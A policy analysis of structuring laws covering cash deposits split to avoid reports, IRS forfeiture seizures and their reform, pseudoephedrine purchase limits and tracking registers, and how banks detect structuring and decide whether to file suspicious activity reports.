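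Another customer has sold a collection of old coins for cash and doesn't want the government to have a file on the sale. He deposits the money in pieces so that the bank won't report it. He wants privacy, but he means to get it by preventing the report, so he meets every part of the test. Ginsburg warned that the government's reading would make people like him felons, and Congress adopted that reading the same year. A jury might still be sympathetic. In 1992 an appeals court considered the case of a man who had received a large cash gift from an eccentric old woman and deposited it in amounts below $10,000. The court refused to let the government keep the money without a trial, because a jury could believe that he was respecting the woman's privacy and protecting her from burglars.

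The third customer arrives with $12,000, and the teller suggests that she deposit $9,000 now and the rest tomorrow. If the teller says only that this will be quicker, and she doesn't know about the report, she has done nothing wrong. If the teller explains that splitting the deposit avoids the report, and she agrees for that reason, she has probably committed a crime, even if nobody told her that splitting is illegal. The teller may also be guilty of assisting her. The casino employee who accompanied Ratzlaf to the banks was one of his codefendants.

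The customer who followed the teller's advice has the best claim to leniency of the three, because someone she had reason to trust led her into the offense. But her deposits look the same in the records as the shop owner's and the coin seller's.

### Seizures from lawful businesses

The government can punish suspected structuring without charging anyone with a crime. It does this through civil forfeiture, in which it brings a case against the money instead of the owner. Agents need a warrant to seize a bank account, and a judge must first find probable cause that the money was involved in structuring. To keep the money, the government then has to show that it was more likely than not involved. From 2005 to 2012 the IRS seized more than $242 million in over 2,500 cases of suspected structuring, according to the Institute for Justice, a legal advocacy group that campaigns against civil forfeiture.

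Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Arnolds Park, Iowa, often deposited fairly small sums. Jeffrey, Richard and Mitch Hirsch supplied snacks and candy to convenience stores on Long Island, New York, and many of their customers paid in cash. The IRS emptied the bank accounts of both businesses without charging anyone, and took more than $446,000 from the Hirsches. Both businesses eventually got their money back. The Institute for Justice, which represented the owners, tells the story from their side in *Beyond Taxes*.

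The inspector general's auditors randomly sampled 306 of 431 closed investigations from fiscal years 2012 through 2014 in which the IRS had seized assets through civil forfeiture, mainly for structuring. They dropped five that did not fit. In 278 cases, they could tell from the available warrant applications, interview records and court papers whether the money was lawful. They found an illegal source or some other illegal activity in 26 of those cases (9 percent) and neither in the other 252 (91 percent), 210 of which involved businesses. The IRS identified tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the remaining 231 cases, the government had kept $17.1 million.

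The 91 percent figure does not show that nine in ten structurers are honest. The sample left out cases in which the IRS used criminal forfeiture, where illegal money may have been more common. The IRS also chose which cases to pursue, and some federal prosecutors encouraged what they called "quick hit" seizures, in which agents took the money soon after spotting the deposits and then negotiated a settlement. The lack of evidence of tax evasion is also weak proof of honesty, because the auditors saw no sign that the IRS had investigated a possible tax crime in most of the 231 cases.

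However, many of these owners had probably committed the offense of structuring under the law as Congress rewrote it in 1994. The auditors obtained records of interviews with owners in 229 of the sampled cases. In 141 of them, the owner knew that cash transactions above $10,000 required some kind of form and admitted to deliberately staying below that amount. In 39, the owner said the aim was to keep the transactions from the government. One "wanted to avoid an audit", like the business owner in Ginsburg's example.

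The stronger criticism is that the IRS often seized money before it knew the owner's purpose. It relied mostly on patterns of deposits, and 210 of the 229 interviews came after the seizure. In 54 cases, owners gave explanations that the auditors considered reasonable, such as limits in an insurance policy or the need to withdraw cash for stock. The auditors could confirm that agents had considered or checked the explanation in only 11 of those cases. In another 30, owners gave reasons that were harder to verify, including advice from a friend or someone at the bank. The shop owner with the insurance policy and the customer with the helpful teller therefore resemble real cases, and agents often left no record of trying to distinguish such people from those who were hiding something.

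Only one of the 301 owners took her civil case to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. In at least 37 cases, the settlement appears to have included a promise not to prosecute. An innocent owner might reasonably give up some of the money to remove the risk of prison.

Settlements also bore little relation to how strong the evidence was. One car dealership denied structuring and said it routinely made deposits below $10,000, but it lost all $262,000 that agents had seized. The same IRS field office seized $500,000 from a gun dealer and returned $450,000, despite evidence that he had structured $940,000 in deposits to avoid an audit.

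### The government's defense

Richard Weber, then head of the IRS's criminal investigation branch, said in a written reply quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* that the program "never violated the structuring laws". Congress had not distinguished between lawful and unlawful money, and Weber thought the auditors had no basis for doing so. The IRS also pointed out that a judge had approved most of the seizures. It told the auditors that agents often seized accounts before talking to owners because an owner who was warned could move the money.

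The government also had a policy argument. Fort (2018), in *Written Testimony of John D, Fort, Chief, Criminal Investigation, Internal Revenue Service*, told a House subcommittee that people use structuring to avoid tax on lawfully earned money as well as to hide the proceeds of crimes such as drug dealing. The auditors partly agreed. They thought the deposit patterns in many cases were compelling and might indicate tax avoidance, and they noted that a CTR is sometimes the only information the IRS has about a cash business.

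The legal defense is largely sound, but it doesn't show that the program was a good use of the law. The judges who approved the warrants almost never saw the owner's explanation. A tax audit would have been the natural response to suspected unpaid tax, but the auditors found signs of a tax audit in only five of the 301 cases. Law enforcement agencies also had a financial interest in seizures. State and local agencies received $24.6 million of the $57.5 million that the government kept from structuring seizures made in fiscal years 2012 through 2015. No direct evidence shows that this money influenced which cases agents chose, but it rewarded quick seizures whether or not they exposed another crime.

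### How the rules changed

On October 17, 2014, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing money for structuring alone when the source was lawful, unless there were exceptional circumstances and a senior official approved. The New York Times published a critical article the same month. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. By the Institute for Justice's count, structuring fell from more than a quarter of all IRS seizures in 2012 to half a percent in 2019.

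The IRS also gave past owners a chance to recover their money. In 2016 it sent more than 1,800 letters to people with a possible claim in 691 cases. It received 464 petitions, Fort testified. The IRS could decide 208 of these itself, and it granted 174 and returned about $9.9 million. The Justice Department had to decide the other 256, which involved court forfeitures, and the IRS recommended relief in 194 of them. The auditors had wanted the IRS to return the money in all 231 of their lawful cases without waiting for petitions, because owners who had faced the threat of prosecution might not want to deal with the government again.

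The *Taxpayer First Act* of 2019 wrote the core of the new policy into the forfeiture section of the U.S. Code. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the property came from an illegal source or the owner structured the money to conceal some other crime. Structuring out of fear of an audit is therefore no longer enough by itself, though structuring to hide criminal tax evasion would be. The IRS must try to find the owners and notify them within 30 days, or within 60 if a court agrees that notice would endanger national security or someone's safety. An owner then has 30 days to ask for a hearing. The IRS must return the property unless a judge finds, normally within another 30 days, probable cause to believe that there was structuring and that it involved either illegal money or an attempt to conceal another crime.

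The judge can now hear the owner's side within a few months of the seizure, which addresses much of what went wrong in the cases the auditors examined. The shop owner, the coin seller and the customer who took the teller's advice should all be able to keep their money from the IRS. But the act restricts only civil seizures by the IRS, and it left the crime itself unchanged. Prosecutors can still charge the coin seller and the teller's customer with structuring. If a jury convicts them, the judge must order them to forfeit all the money involved, even if all of it was lawful.

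## Cumulative limits on pseudoephedrine purchases

Buying too much cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine can be a crime whatever the buyer's purpose, whereas splitting a cash deposit is a crime only if the customer means to avoid a report. Congress adopted this stricter approach to cold medicine in 2006. For the previous decade, federal rules on retail sales had targeted unusually large purchases.

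### From large sales to running totals

Until the mid-1990s, cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine were exempt from the federal controls on drug ingredients. Illegal laboratories mostly used ephedrine, a related medicine. In 1994 ephedrine tablets lost their exemption, and the DEA required sellers to record sales of any size. The laboratories then turned to medicines that were still exempt. According to the DEA's *Removal of Exemption for Certain Pseudoephedrine Products* (1996), at least 28 percent of the methamphetamine laboratories the agency helped seize in 1995 were using pseudoephedrine.

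That 1996 regulation set a threshold of 48 grams for a single retail sale, twice what the DEA had first proposed. This amount was equivalent to 976 tablets of 60 milligrams, enough for one person to take the maximum recommended dose for 244 days. A shop that kept each sale for personal use below the threshold did not have to register with the DEA, record the sale or keep the medicine behind the counter.

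The DEA assured commenters that its threshold of 976 tablets applied to each sale, not to a customer's total purchases over a month. Several had feared that a monthly total would require shops to record every sale, and that some might stop stocking the medicine as a result. The DEA estimated that its controls could affect 750,000 retailers. It was worried about buyers like the man who asked a pharmacist for 300 tablets, gradually worked up to 10,000, and then ordered 50,000 more. The threshold would catch him, but not someone who bought 900 tablets at each of ten shops.

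Laboratories kept spreading, and in 2004 law enforcement agencies reported more than 24,000 laboratory incidents, the highest number on record, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a study of how states restricted pseudoephedrine. (An incident may be a working laboratory, a dump site, or a find of chemicals or glassware.) That year Oklahoma became the first state to require customers to show photo identification and pharmacists to keep the medicine behind the counter and log every sale. More than 30 other states had passed laws on retail sales by November 2005, and the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act then set national limits.

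### Who can break each limit

The act divides responsibility between sellers and buyers.

| Federal limit on pseudoephedrine | Who must obey it |
|---|---|
| 3.6 grams to one customer in a day | Each shop or mail-order seller |
| 7.5 grams to one customer in 30 days | Mail-order sellers and mobile vendors, such as kiosks |
| 9 grams in 30 days from all sellers together, with no more than 7.5 grams of it shipped | The buyer |

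Federal law sets no 30-day limit for an ordinary shop, which may have no way of knowing what a customer has bought elsewhere. Under the U.S. Code, a seller is liable for exceeding the daily limit only if the seller knows at the time that the sale is a violation, "independent of consulting the logbook" in which the shop records its sales. So a clerk who forgets that a customer came in that morning is not liable, even if the morning's sale is in the book. The cash rules are stricter on casinos, which are responsible for what their employees learn from the casino's records.

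The buyer commits an offense by "knowingly or intentionally" purchasing more than 9 grams in 30 days, regardless of what they plan to do with the medicine. For a first conviction, the U.S. Code allows up to a year in prison, a fine of at least $1,000, or both. Someone with two or more earlier drug convictions faces between 90 days and three years in prison and a fine of at least $5,000.

The limit applies whatever the buyer's purpose, so it doesn't depend on pharmacists judging intent, which they can't do. Purpose also makes little difference to the harm, since a box of tablets is just as useful to a drug laboratory if the buyer was doing a neighbor a favor and asked no questions. Because the limit also applies to people with a medical need, it has to be high enough that they seldom reach it.

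### Separate logbooks

The purchase limits took effect in April 2006, but shops did not have to keep federal logbooks until the end of September. Since then, the U.S. Code's *Regulation of listed chemicals and certain machines* has required customers to show photo identification and sign for the medicine. The logbook must contain the customer's name and address, the product and quantity, and the date and time, and the shop must keep each entry for two years. The only exception is a single package with no more than 60 milligrams of pseudoephedrine. Giving false information can lead to five years in prison, far more than the penalty for buying too much.

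Mail-order sellers can't check a buyer's identification in person, so the Code of Federal Regulations' *Retail Sale of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006) requires them to obtain a copy of it before shipping. They must also report their sales to the DEA every month.

The regulations let a shop keep its logbook at the place of sale or at one central location belonging to the same seller. A chain can therefore combine the records of its own branches, but federal law doesn't require it to share them with competitors. Suppose a man buys 3.6 grams at each of three unrelated pharmacies on the same day. His total of 10.8 grams exceeds the buyer's limit, but each logbook contains one lawful sale. To discover the total, police would need a reason to look for his name, and would then have to visit all three pharmacies and compare the logbooks.

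This is much like the problem of cash deposits at different banks, but here many states decided to put records of everyone's small purchases in one place. These records intrude less on privacy than records of cash deposits would, because they cover one kind of medicine and the law allows their use only for enforcing the drug laws or recalling a product. They still contain information about people's health, and police can see them.

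### A sale checked by the shared register

By December 2012, 19 states had electronic systems that could block a sale, and 17 of them used the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which links pharmacies in all participating states. The medicine's manufacturers pay for NPLEx through their trade association, and states use it for free. The manufacturers have a commercial interest in the system because it offers an alternative to requiring prescriptions.

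Suppose Owen, who lives near the Kentucky-Tennessee border, has bought 7.2 grams in Kentucky over the past two weeks. He now asks a Tennessee pharmacy for a 2.4-gram box. The pharmacist checks his driver's license and enters his details and the product. The software looks up his purchases from the past 30 days in every participating state, adds the new box to the 7.2 grams it finds, and gets 9.6. This is over the limit, so the pharmacist gets a stop-sale alert and refuses the sale. Owen could still buy a box with 1.8 grams or less, or wait until his earliest purchase is more than 30 days old. If his total had been within the limit, the sale would have gone through and been added to his record.

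Most such systems let the pharmacist override the alert in certain conditions, for example if the customer threatens violence. The sale then goes through and is recorded as an "exceedance". NPLEx can also block a sale for reasons other than quantity, such as the customer's age or, in some cases, an earlier conviction for making methamphetamine.

GAO obtained figures on sales and blocks from Appriss, the company that runs the software.

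| Period | States using NPLEx | Purchases | Blocked attempts | Grams sold | Grams blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 11 | 15,479,147 | 435,406 | 31,089,533 | 1,142,032 |
| January–July 2012 | 17 | 18,729,125 | 500,031 | 38,741,225 | 1,412,451 |

In both periods, the register blocked about one attempt for every 36 or 37 purchases. This ratio shows that pharmacies were enforcing the limit, but it doesn't measure how much medicine the blocks kept from laboratories. One person who tries three pharmacies in an afternoon may account for three blocks, and the ratio doesn't distinguish suppliers from people who have lost count of their purchases.

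### Honest buyers who reach the limit

An ordinary household can exceed the limit if one person does the shopping. DEA's *General Information Regarding the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005* (2006) has a table converting the limits into tablets. The limits count only the pseudoephedrine itself, not the rest of the salt, so a tablet labeled 120 milligrams counts as a little less than that. At this strength, the daily limit of 3.6 grams allows 36 tablets, and the 9-gram limit allows 91.

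An adult who takes one of these tablets twice a day needs 60 in 30 days. She has to buy them on at least two different days, but she stays well below the 30-day limit of 91. If she also buys for her husband, who takes the same dose, she needs 120, and the 91 she can legally buy would last them less than 23 days. The limit applies to each buyer rather than each patient, so neither of them would come close to it if he bought his own. If he can't leave the house, he could try ordering by mail, which has a lower limit of 76 tablets and requires acceptable identification. Otherwise the couple must find another buyer or do without for a week.

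A similar errand led to an arrest in Indiana, which had a stricter limit of 3 grams of pseudoephedrine in any seven days. In March 2009, Sally Harpold bought a box of Zyrtec-D for her husband at a pharmacy in one town and, less than a week later, a box of Mucinex-D for her adult daughter in another. Together the boxes contained 3.6 grams. Police arrested her at home on July 30 for a misdemeanor punishable by up to 60 days in jail and a $500 fine, according to a local newspaper report quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

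Reason's *Hoosier Grandmother Arrested for Buying Cold Medication* noted that nobody believed Harpold was making methamphetamine or helping someone who was, and the county prosecutor, Nina Alexander, did not claim otherwise. Boing Boing's *Indiana prosecutor says she's duty bound to prosecute grandma* (2009) quotes Alexander's statement that the public has a responsibility to know the law and that "ignorance of the law is no excuse". These outlets were hostile to the prosecution, but the prosecutor's own position confirms that Harpold's innocent purpose was no defense.

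Harpold's purchases were well within the federal limit. A shared register with a stop-sale at Indiana's limit would have spared her the arrest, because the second pharmacist would have refused to sell her the Mucinex-D. Her daughter would have had to buy it herself. A refusal at the counter burdens an honest customer much less than a criminal charge, and she learns from it that the limit exists.

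### Buying under more names

A register can enforce a cumulative limit only on the identities that buyers present. If each identity can buy at most 9 grams in 30 days, a group needs at least ten identities to collect 90 grams in that time. Visiting more shops or making smaller purchases does not reduce that number.

The cap therefore makes splitting more expensive than a reporting threshold does. A lone person can avoid a cash report by making extra trips to the bank, but the organizer of a medicine-buying group has to recruit more people or obtain more identity documents. If each identity costs c, the group must spend at least c times Q/L on identities, in addition to the price of the medicine. Halving the limit would double the number of identities the group needs, but it would also stop many more families from buying the medicine they need. Making identities harder to obtain or borrow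 would raise the group's costs without affecting how much honest customers can buy.

Organizers could obtain more identities fairly cheaply by paying other people to buy for them. GAO reported that a box costing $7 or less could be resold for $30 to $100, which left plenty to pay buyers. Recruits included students, gang members, and homeless, elderly and mentally disabled people. Some groups consisted of a drug user's relatives and friends. Others sold large quantities to brokers, who often resold them to Mexican trafficking organizations with large laboratories in California.

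Smurfing can take fewer people when they use false IDs. In 2012, after a routine traffic stop, police in Tennessee uncovered a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy more than 664 grams of pseudoephedrine. The tracking system had blocked only one of their purchases, for 2.4 grams. It had worked as designed, because each name had stayed within its limit. Pharmacies had checked the IDs, but the IDs did not show that dozens of customers were the same few people.

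The limit is easier to evade when production requires less pseudoephedrine. From about 2007, a new technique allowed drug users to make small amounts for themselves with less pseudoephedrine than before. Someone supplying only himself might need a few relatives to buy it for him instead of an organized ring. GAO reported that federal, state and local officials mainly blamed the new technique and smurfing for the later rise in methamphetamine laboratories. The two causes probably reinforced each other.

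### How blocking affects investigations

Before Indiana and Tennessee joined NPLEx, their electronic systems recorded purchases but let people exceed the limit. Police could then search the records for offenders, and an illegal purchase could help them get a warrant to enter a house suspected of containing a laboratory. After the states switched to stop-sales, which block purchases over the limit, officials in both complained that suspects were harder to identify and investigations took longer. Someone who would once have broken the law by buying a fourth box is now refused the sale, so they don't complete a purchase offense.

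The complaint is reasonable, but blocking doesn't hide everything. NPLEx records blocked attempts as well as purchases, and police can search by person or pharmacy or ask for an email whenever a particular person buys the medicine. A Tennessee task force requested these emails for a man it already suspected, and after he made a purchase it found that he had sold the medicine to a methamphetamine maker in Mississippi. In Iowa, after officers had found a suspect, they used the records to estimate how much medicine he had diverted and to work out which shops might have video of him.

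Police lose an easy way to turn an unknown customer into a suspect. Under the older systems, they got that lead only after the customer had obtained the extra medicine, which might already have reached a laboratory by the time an officer saw the record. Those systems also produced false positives. Harpold, for example, had exceeded Indiana's limit too, and police could not distinguish her from a supplier by the total in a database.

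Smurfing weakens both approaches. A recruited buyer who stays within the limit is not blocked and can't be charged with exceeding it. False IDs also make the records less useful in court, because the name in the register may not be the buyer's. An advisory board of federal, state and local officials said that prosecutors had come to prefer eyewitness accounts and surveillance before bringing charges. Police therefore had to spend many hours watching purchases, which an electronic register might have been expected to make unnecessary.

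### What happened to laboratories

The first round of restrictions appears to have worked. Laboratory incidents fell from more than 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, and officials attributed most of the decline to state and federal limits on sales. The decline began in 2005, before the federal act, so state laws probably caused much of it. But incidents rose to more than 15,000 in 2010, even though the federal limits had not changed.

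The best evidence for the early effect comes from comparing states that restricted sales at different times. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, used these differences in timing to separate the effect of the laws from nationwide trends. They estimated that the restrictions reduced the number of laboratories operating in a state by 36 percent, a large effect, though smaller than the national fall of about 70 percent might suggest.

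Electronic tracking has a weaker record. Three states had used it the longest by the time of GAO's study.

| State | Tracking began | Incidents in 2004 | Incidents in 2007 | Incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | June 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 |

Incidents might have risen even faster without tracking, so these figures do not prove that it was useless. The Tennessee Comptroller (2013) made a more informative comparison and found that trends in four states with several years of statewide tracking, including these three, were no different from those in other states with many laboratories. If tracking had kept a large share of the medicine from reaching laboratories, the trends should have differed.

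Incident counts are also an awkward measure of success because they depend on how hard police look, and tracking can raise them by helping police find laboratories. Funding affects the counts as well. Agencies have to report an incident to the DEA only if the DEA pays for the cleanup, and its cleanup fund was empty for much of 2011. The true totals for that year were probably higher than the reported ones, which makes the increases in the table more striking.

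### Requiring a prescription

Oregon began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine in July 2006, and Mississippi did so in July 2010. Neither state capped the amount that could be prescribed. Each buyer had to persuade a doctor or another prescriber that the medicine was needed, and this requirement took the place of a running total. It raises c in the earlier calculation, because recruiting someone with a driver's license is no longer enough.

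In Mississippi, incidents fell 66 percent from their peak, to about 321 in 2011. In Oregon, they had already fallen nearly 63 percent between 2004 and 2005, before the prescription rule, and they continued to fall afterward. Police in both states said the rule had made a large difference.

Declines in neighboring states make it harder to isolate the effect of prescription rules. Between 2005 and 2011, incidents fell by 76 percent in California and 94 percent in Washington, and neither state required a prescription. Most of Mississippi's neighbors also reported declines of more than half between 2009 and 2011, although the empty cleanup fund may have exaggerated them. After adjusting for factors such as police presence, drug arrests and distance from the Mexican border, GAO still found that Oregon's rate fell by more than 90 percent after the rule. This finding conflicts with research published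 in 2012 by Strauberg and Sharma, among others. GAO thought differences in the statistical models and the date of the data probably explained the disagreement. Prescription rules look more effective than tracking, but the size of their effect is uncertain.

Some buyers crossed state lines. Tracking records show that people with Oregon IDs made more than 30,000 purchases in neighboring states between October 2011 and August 2012, and people with Mississippi IDs made more than 172,000 over a somewhat longer period. Some of these buyers surely wanted the medicine for colds. But when Oregon's narcotics officers could trace the pseudoephedrine found at a laboratory, it had always come from another state. Arkansas and Alabama responded by tightening their rules for out-of-state buyers. Alabama, for instance, began asking residents of prescription-only states for a prescription.

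The rule's effect on patients is harder to determine. In Mississippi, combined sales and prescriptions fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Sales of phenylephrine, the main over-the-counter substitute, did not rise. Some of the lost sales had probably been going to laboratories, and some had moved to other states, but some patients must have gone without the medicine. Others paid for a doctor's appointment, though a telephone call was sometimes enough. Pharmacy boards in both states reported few or no complaints, which suggests that most people managed. This is weak evidence about patients who went without, because they were unlikely to complain to the pharmacy board.

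### Laboratories and the drug supply

The state restrictions reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by more than a third, but Dobkin and colleagues found no evidence that the restrictions changed methamphetamine consumption.

One likely reason is that most American laboratories were tiny. From 2008 to 2011, more than 87 percent of those whose capacity police recorded could make less than two ounces at a time. The DEA estimated around the end of this period that Mexican trafficking organizations produced about 80 percent of the methamphetamine Americans consumed. If small domestic laboratories made the rest, closing 36 percent of them would have removed about 7 percent of the supply, a loss that traffickers could have replaced with imports. The calculation is rough because laboratories differ in size and the figures come from different years, but it shows why closing many laboratories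 could have little effect on users.

Restricting ingredients can affect the drug supply if it reaches the large producers. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied a 1995 government operation that disrupted the supply of ingredients much further up the chain than the pharmacy counter. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial reduction in property or violent crime, and the effects were largely temporary, as producers found other sources.

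Limits on retail purchases were unlikely to do the same. They affected large producers only through the brokers who bought from smurfing groups, and they could not affect laboratories in Mexico. Small laboratories had become rare in Oregon by 2011, but a regional threat assessment still described crystal methamphetamine as highly available there, because traffickers brought it in from Mexico and other states.

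Closing small laboratories was still valuable because they cause fires and explosions and leave toxic waste in homes, harming people who never take the drug. Police reported that laboratories had affected more than 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011, and the DEA spent more than $142 million on cleanup over roughly the same period. Tennessee took 1,625 children out of homes with laboratories between 2007 and 2011 and spent about $70.1 million on their foster care. In Oregon, an official at the Department of Human Services said the state had not had to remove a child from a home with an active laboratory since 2007.

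## Telling deliberate splitting from ordinary behaviour

A pharmacy's register can refuse a sale without anyone knowing why the customer wants the medicine. A bank looking for structuring has a harder job, because a shop owner whose insurance covers only a limited amount of cash and a man hiding the sale of his coins can make identical deposits. The bank has to notice deposits that look split, then learn enough about the customer to judge why. Under FinCEN's 2005 ruling *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, banks and credit unions must have systems for identifying transactions and accounts that show signs of suspicious activity. What a bank monitors, and how closely, should depend on its customers, products and locations.

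### Rules and comparisons

The simplest systems apply fixed rules to cash transactions. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners from the FFIEC, a council of federal financial regulators, gives several examples. One rule lists cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000. Another covers smaller transactions, such as $3,000 each, that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. The manual also warns against a structuring filter based only on daily cash totals above $10,000, because it would find customers who trigger a CTR but miss those who avoid one.

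A 15-day window can catch splitting that the one-day aggregation rule misses. A busy shop's deposits may trigger it too, but they would lead only to a review of the shop's account, not to the automatic government report that a longer aggregation window would produce.

Anyone who knows a bank's rules can avoid triggering them, for example by depositing $6,500 at irregular intervals. The figures in the examiners' manual are public, but they are only illustrative, and each bank chooses its own. Tariq, Kaja and Hassani (2026) leave such rules out of *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* because publishing them could help launderers. Two of the three work at the bank ING and the payments company Adyen.

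More elaborate systems compare customers with their own past or with similar customers. If a florist has deposited about $2,000 a week for years and starts depositing $9,500 three times a week, the change stands out. But a customer's history can't reveal a change if the customer has structured deposits since opening the account. FFIEC gives the example of a check-cashing business that deposits large amounts of cash. Such businesses normally withdraw cash to pay their customers, so the deposits are odd even if this one has always made them. Comparison with similar businesses also picks out honest businesses that are merely unusual. A cash-only restaurant like Carole Hinders's would look strange beside restaurants that take cards.

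Bank employees can notice things that aren't in account records. A customer who asks the teller what the reporting threshold is, then takes back $2,000 of an $11,000 deposit, gives much better evidence of purpose than any series of amounts. Staff can also find signs that cash was split before it reached the bank, such as when someone uses it to buy money orders at several shops and deposits those instead. According to the FFIEC, such money orders often have consecutive numbers, come in groups totaling less than $3,000 or $10,000, and bear the same handwriting or small mark.

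### Why most alerts are wrong

Even an accurate rule produces mostly false positives when few customers structure their transactions. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 1,000,000 customers do, and the bank's rule flags 90 percent of them and 2 percent of everyone else. The rule flags 900 structurers and 19,980 other customers, so only about 4 percent of its alerts are correct.

Now suppose staff review every alert, ask about the customer's business and check any explanation. They clear 95 percent of the innocent customers but also 10 percent of the structurers.

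| Stage | Structurers | Other customers | Share who structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the rule | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| Still suspicious after review | 810 | 999 | 44.8% |

The same result follows from multiplying odds. The odds that a customer is a structurer start at 1 to 999. A structurer is 45 times as likely as other customers to trigger the rule (90 percent against 2 percent), and 18 times as likely to still look suspicious after the review (90 percent against 5 percent). Multiplying 1 by 45 and by 18 gives odds of 810 to 999.

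Catching more structurers would improve the accuracy of the alerts only slightly. Even if the rule caught all 1,000, fewer than 5 percent of its alerts would be right. Halving the share of innocent customers it flags, from 2 percent to 1 percent, would raise the share of correct alerts to 8.3 percent. For half the alerts to be right without a review, the rule could flag only about 1 in 1,100 innocent customers.

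The review is so effective because it brings in new information, such as an insurance policy or a contract for the sale of a car. A reviewer who only looked at the same deposits again would have no good way to tell the two groups apart. Gathering this information also makes review expensive. At half an hour each, the 20,880 alerts would take about 10,440 hours, roughly a year's work for six people. Tariq and colleagues write that banks spend tens of millions of euros a year processing alerts, and that much laundering goes undetected because experts are so busy discarding false alerts.

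### From an alert to a report

A bank must file a SAR on transactions totaling at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve money laundering or other illegal activity, or that someone designed them to evade the reporting rules. The same standard applies to transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose or are out of character for the customer, if the bank has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

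This standard requires much less than proof. In the example, a customer who still looks suspicious after review has a nearly even chance of structuring, so filing seems reasonable at that point. A customer whom the rule has merely flagged has about a 4 percent chance, which is hardly a reason for suspicion.

Similarly, guidance issued by FinCEN and four other federal agencies on October 9, 2025 says that deposits near $10,000 do not require a SAR unless there is some reason to suspect evasion. The guidance did not change the law, and banks must still have programs designed to detect structuring. They can keep using automated rules that flag deposits of $9,500, provided they treat a flag as a reason to investigate.

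The agencies also tried to reduce the paperwork around these decisions. Their guidance states that institutions have no duty to review a customer again after each SAR. People had come to assume this duty from FinCEN's suggestion in 2000 that institutions report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Banks also don't have to record why they decided against filing, and if they choose to, a short statement is usually enough. A bank that feels obliged to write a long defense of every cleared alert may find it easier to file a SAR instead.

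Financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). About 1.25 million of them, or 26 percent, cited structuring. Many of these probably cited other activity too, since one report can list several kinds. The fiscal year ended nine days before the new guidance came out, so the figures cannot show whether it has reduced filings.

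### The incentive to over-report

The guidance lets banks file when they don't have to, and they have a strong reason to do so. Federal law protects a bank from civil liability to a customer it reports, even if the report was voluntary, while a bank that fails to report can face a large fine. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, in three cases, one of them against TD Bank.

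*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) is the first formal analysis of this incentive. In the model, banks monitor transactions and send reports to the government, which uses them to choose whom to investigate and fines banks that fail to report money laundering. If the fines are too high, banks also report transactions that are less suspicious, and the reports become less informative.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose filing a report costs a bank c, and the fine for a missed case is F. Let p be the probability that a customer is breaking the law, and q the probability that the authorities later find out and fine the bank for not filing. On average, filing saves the bank money when p × q × F is greater than c. If c is $100, q is 1 percent and F is $1 million, the bank should file on anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of guilt. That includes all 20,880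 customers flagged in the earlier example, so the bank has no reason to pay for a review. With a fine of $10 million, the cutoff falls to 0.1 percent, which is the chance that a customer chosen at random is structuring.

Suppose investigators have time to look into 1,000 reports, chosen at random. If the bank reviews its alerts before filing, about 448 of those reports will concern structurers. If it files on every alert, only about 43 will, even though its reports cover 900 structurers in total instead of 810.

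Takáts found the available evidence consistent with the model. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, tested the effect of official pressure more directly, using confidential Italian data on inspections and on the number and quality of banks' reports. They compared the change in reporting at inspected banks with the trend at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports.

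The Italian result is evidence that pressure can produce useful reports, but it does not refute Takáts's model, which concerns fines so high that banks report too much. An inspection may instead correct a bank that has been reporting too little. Pressure could improve reporting up to a point and worsen it beyond that.

Regulators have long known about the problem. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the reason the United States and Europe moved from fixed rules toward having banks concentrate on their greatest risks. That gives banks more discretion, which is uncomfortable to use if an examiner may later disagree. When FinCEN asked in 2020 how to make anti-money-laundering programs more effective, commenters replied that unclear or inconsistent expectations from examiners made it hard to decide where to put resources. FinCEN (2026)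 proposed a broad reform of these programs in April, partly to produce more useful results for law enforcement. The examiners' manual already states that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, and it instructs examiners to concentrate on the bank's procedures.

A few large banks could considerably change the total number of suspicious activity reports. The ten institutions that filed the most accounted for about 45 percent of the reports in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

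Investigators mostly say the reports are useful. In a survey of about 1,400 users of FinCEN's search tool, 90 percent said the data, which includes CTRs as well as SARs, had helped them identify new leads. FinCEN cautions that response rates were low and that it did not check whether respondents were typical. Users who find the tool helpful may have been more willing to respond.

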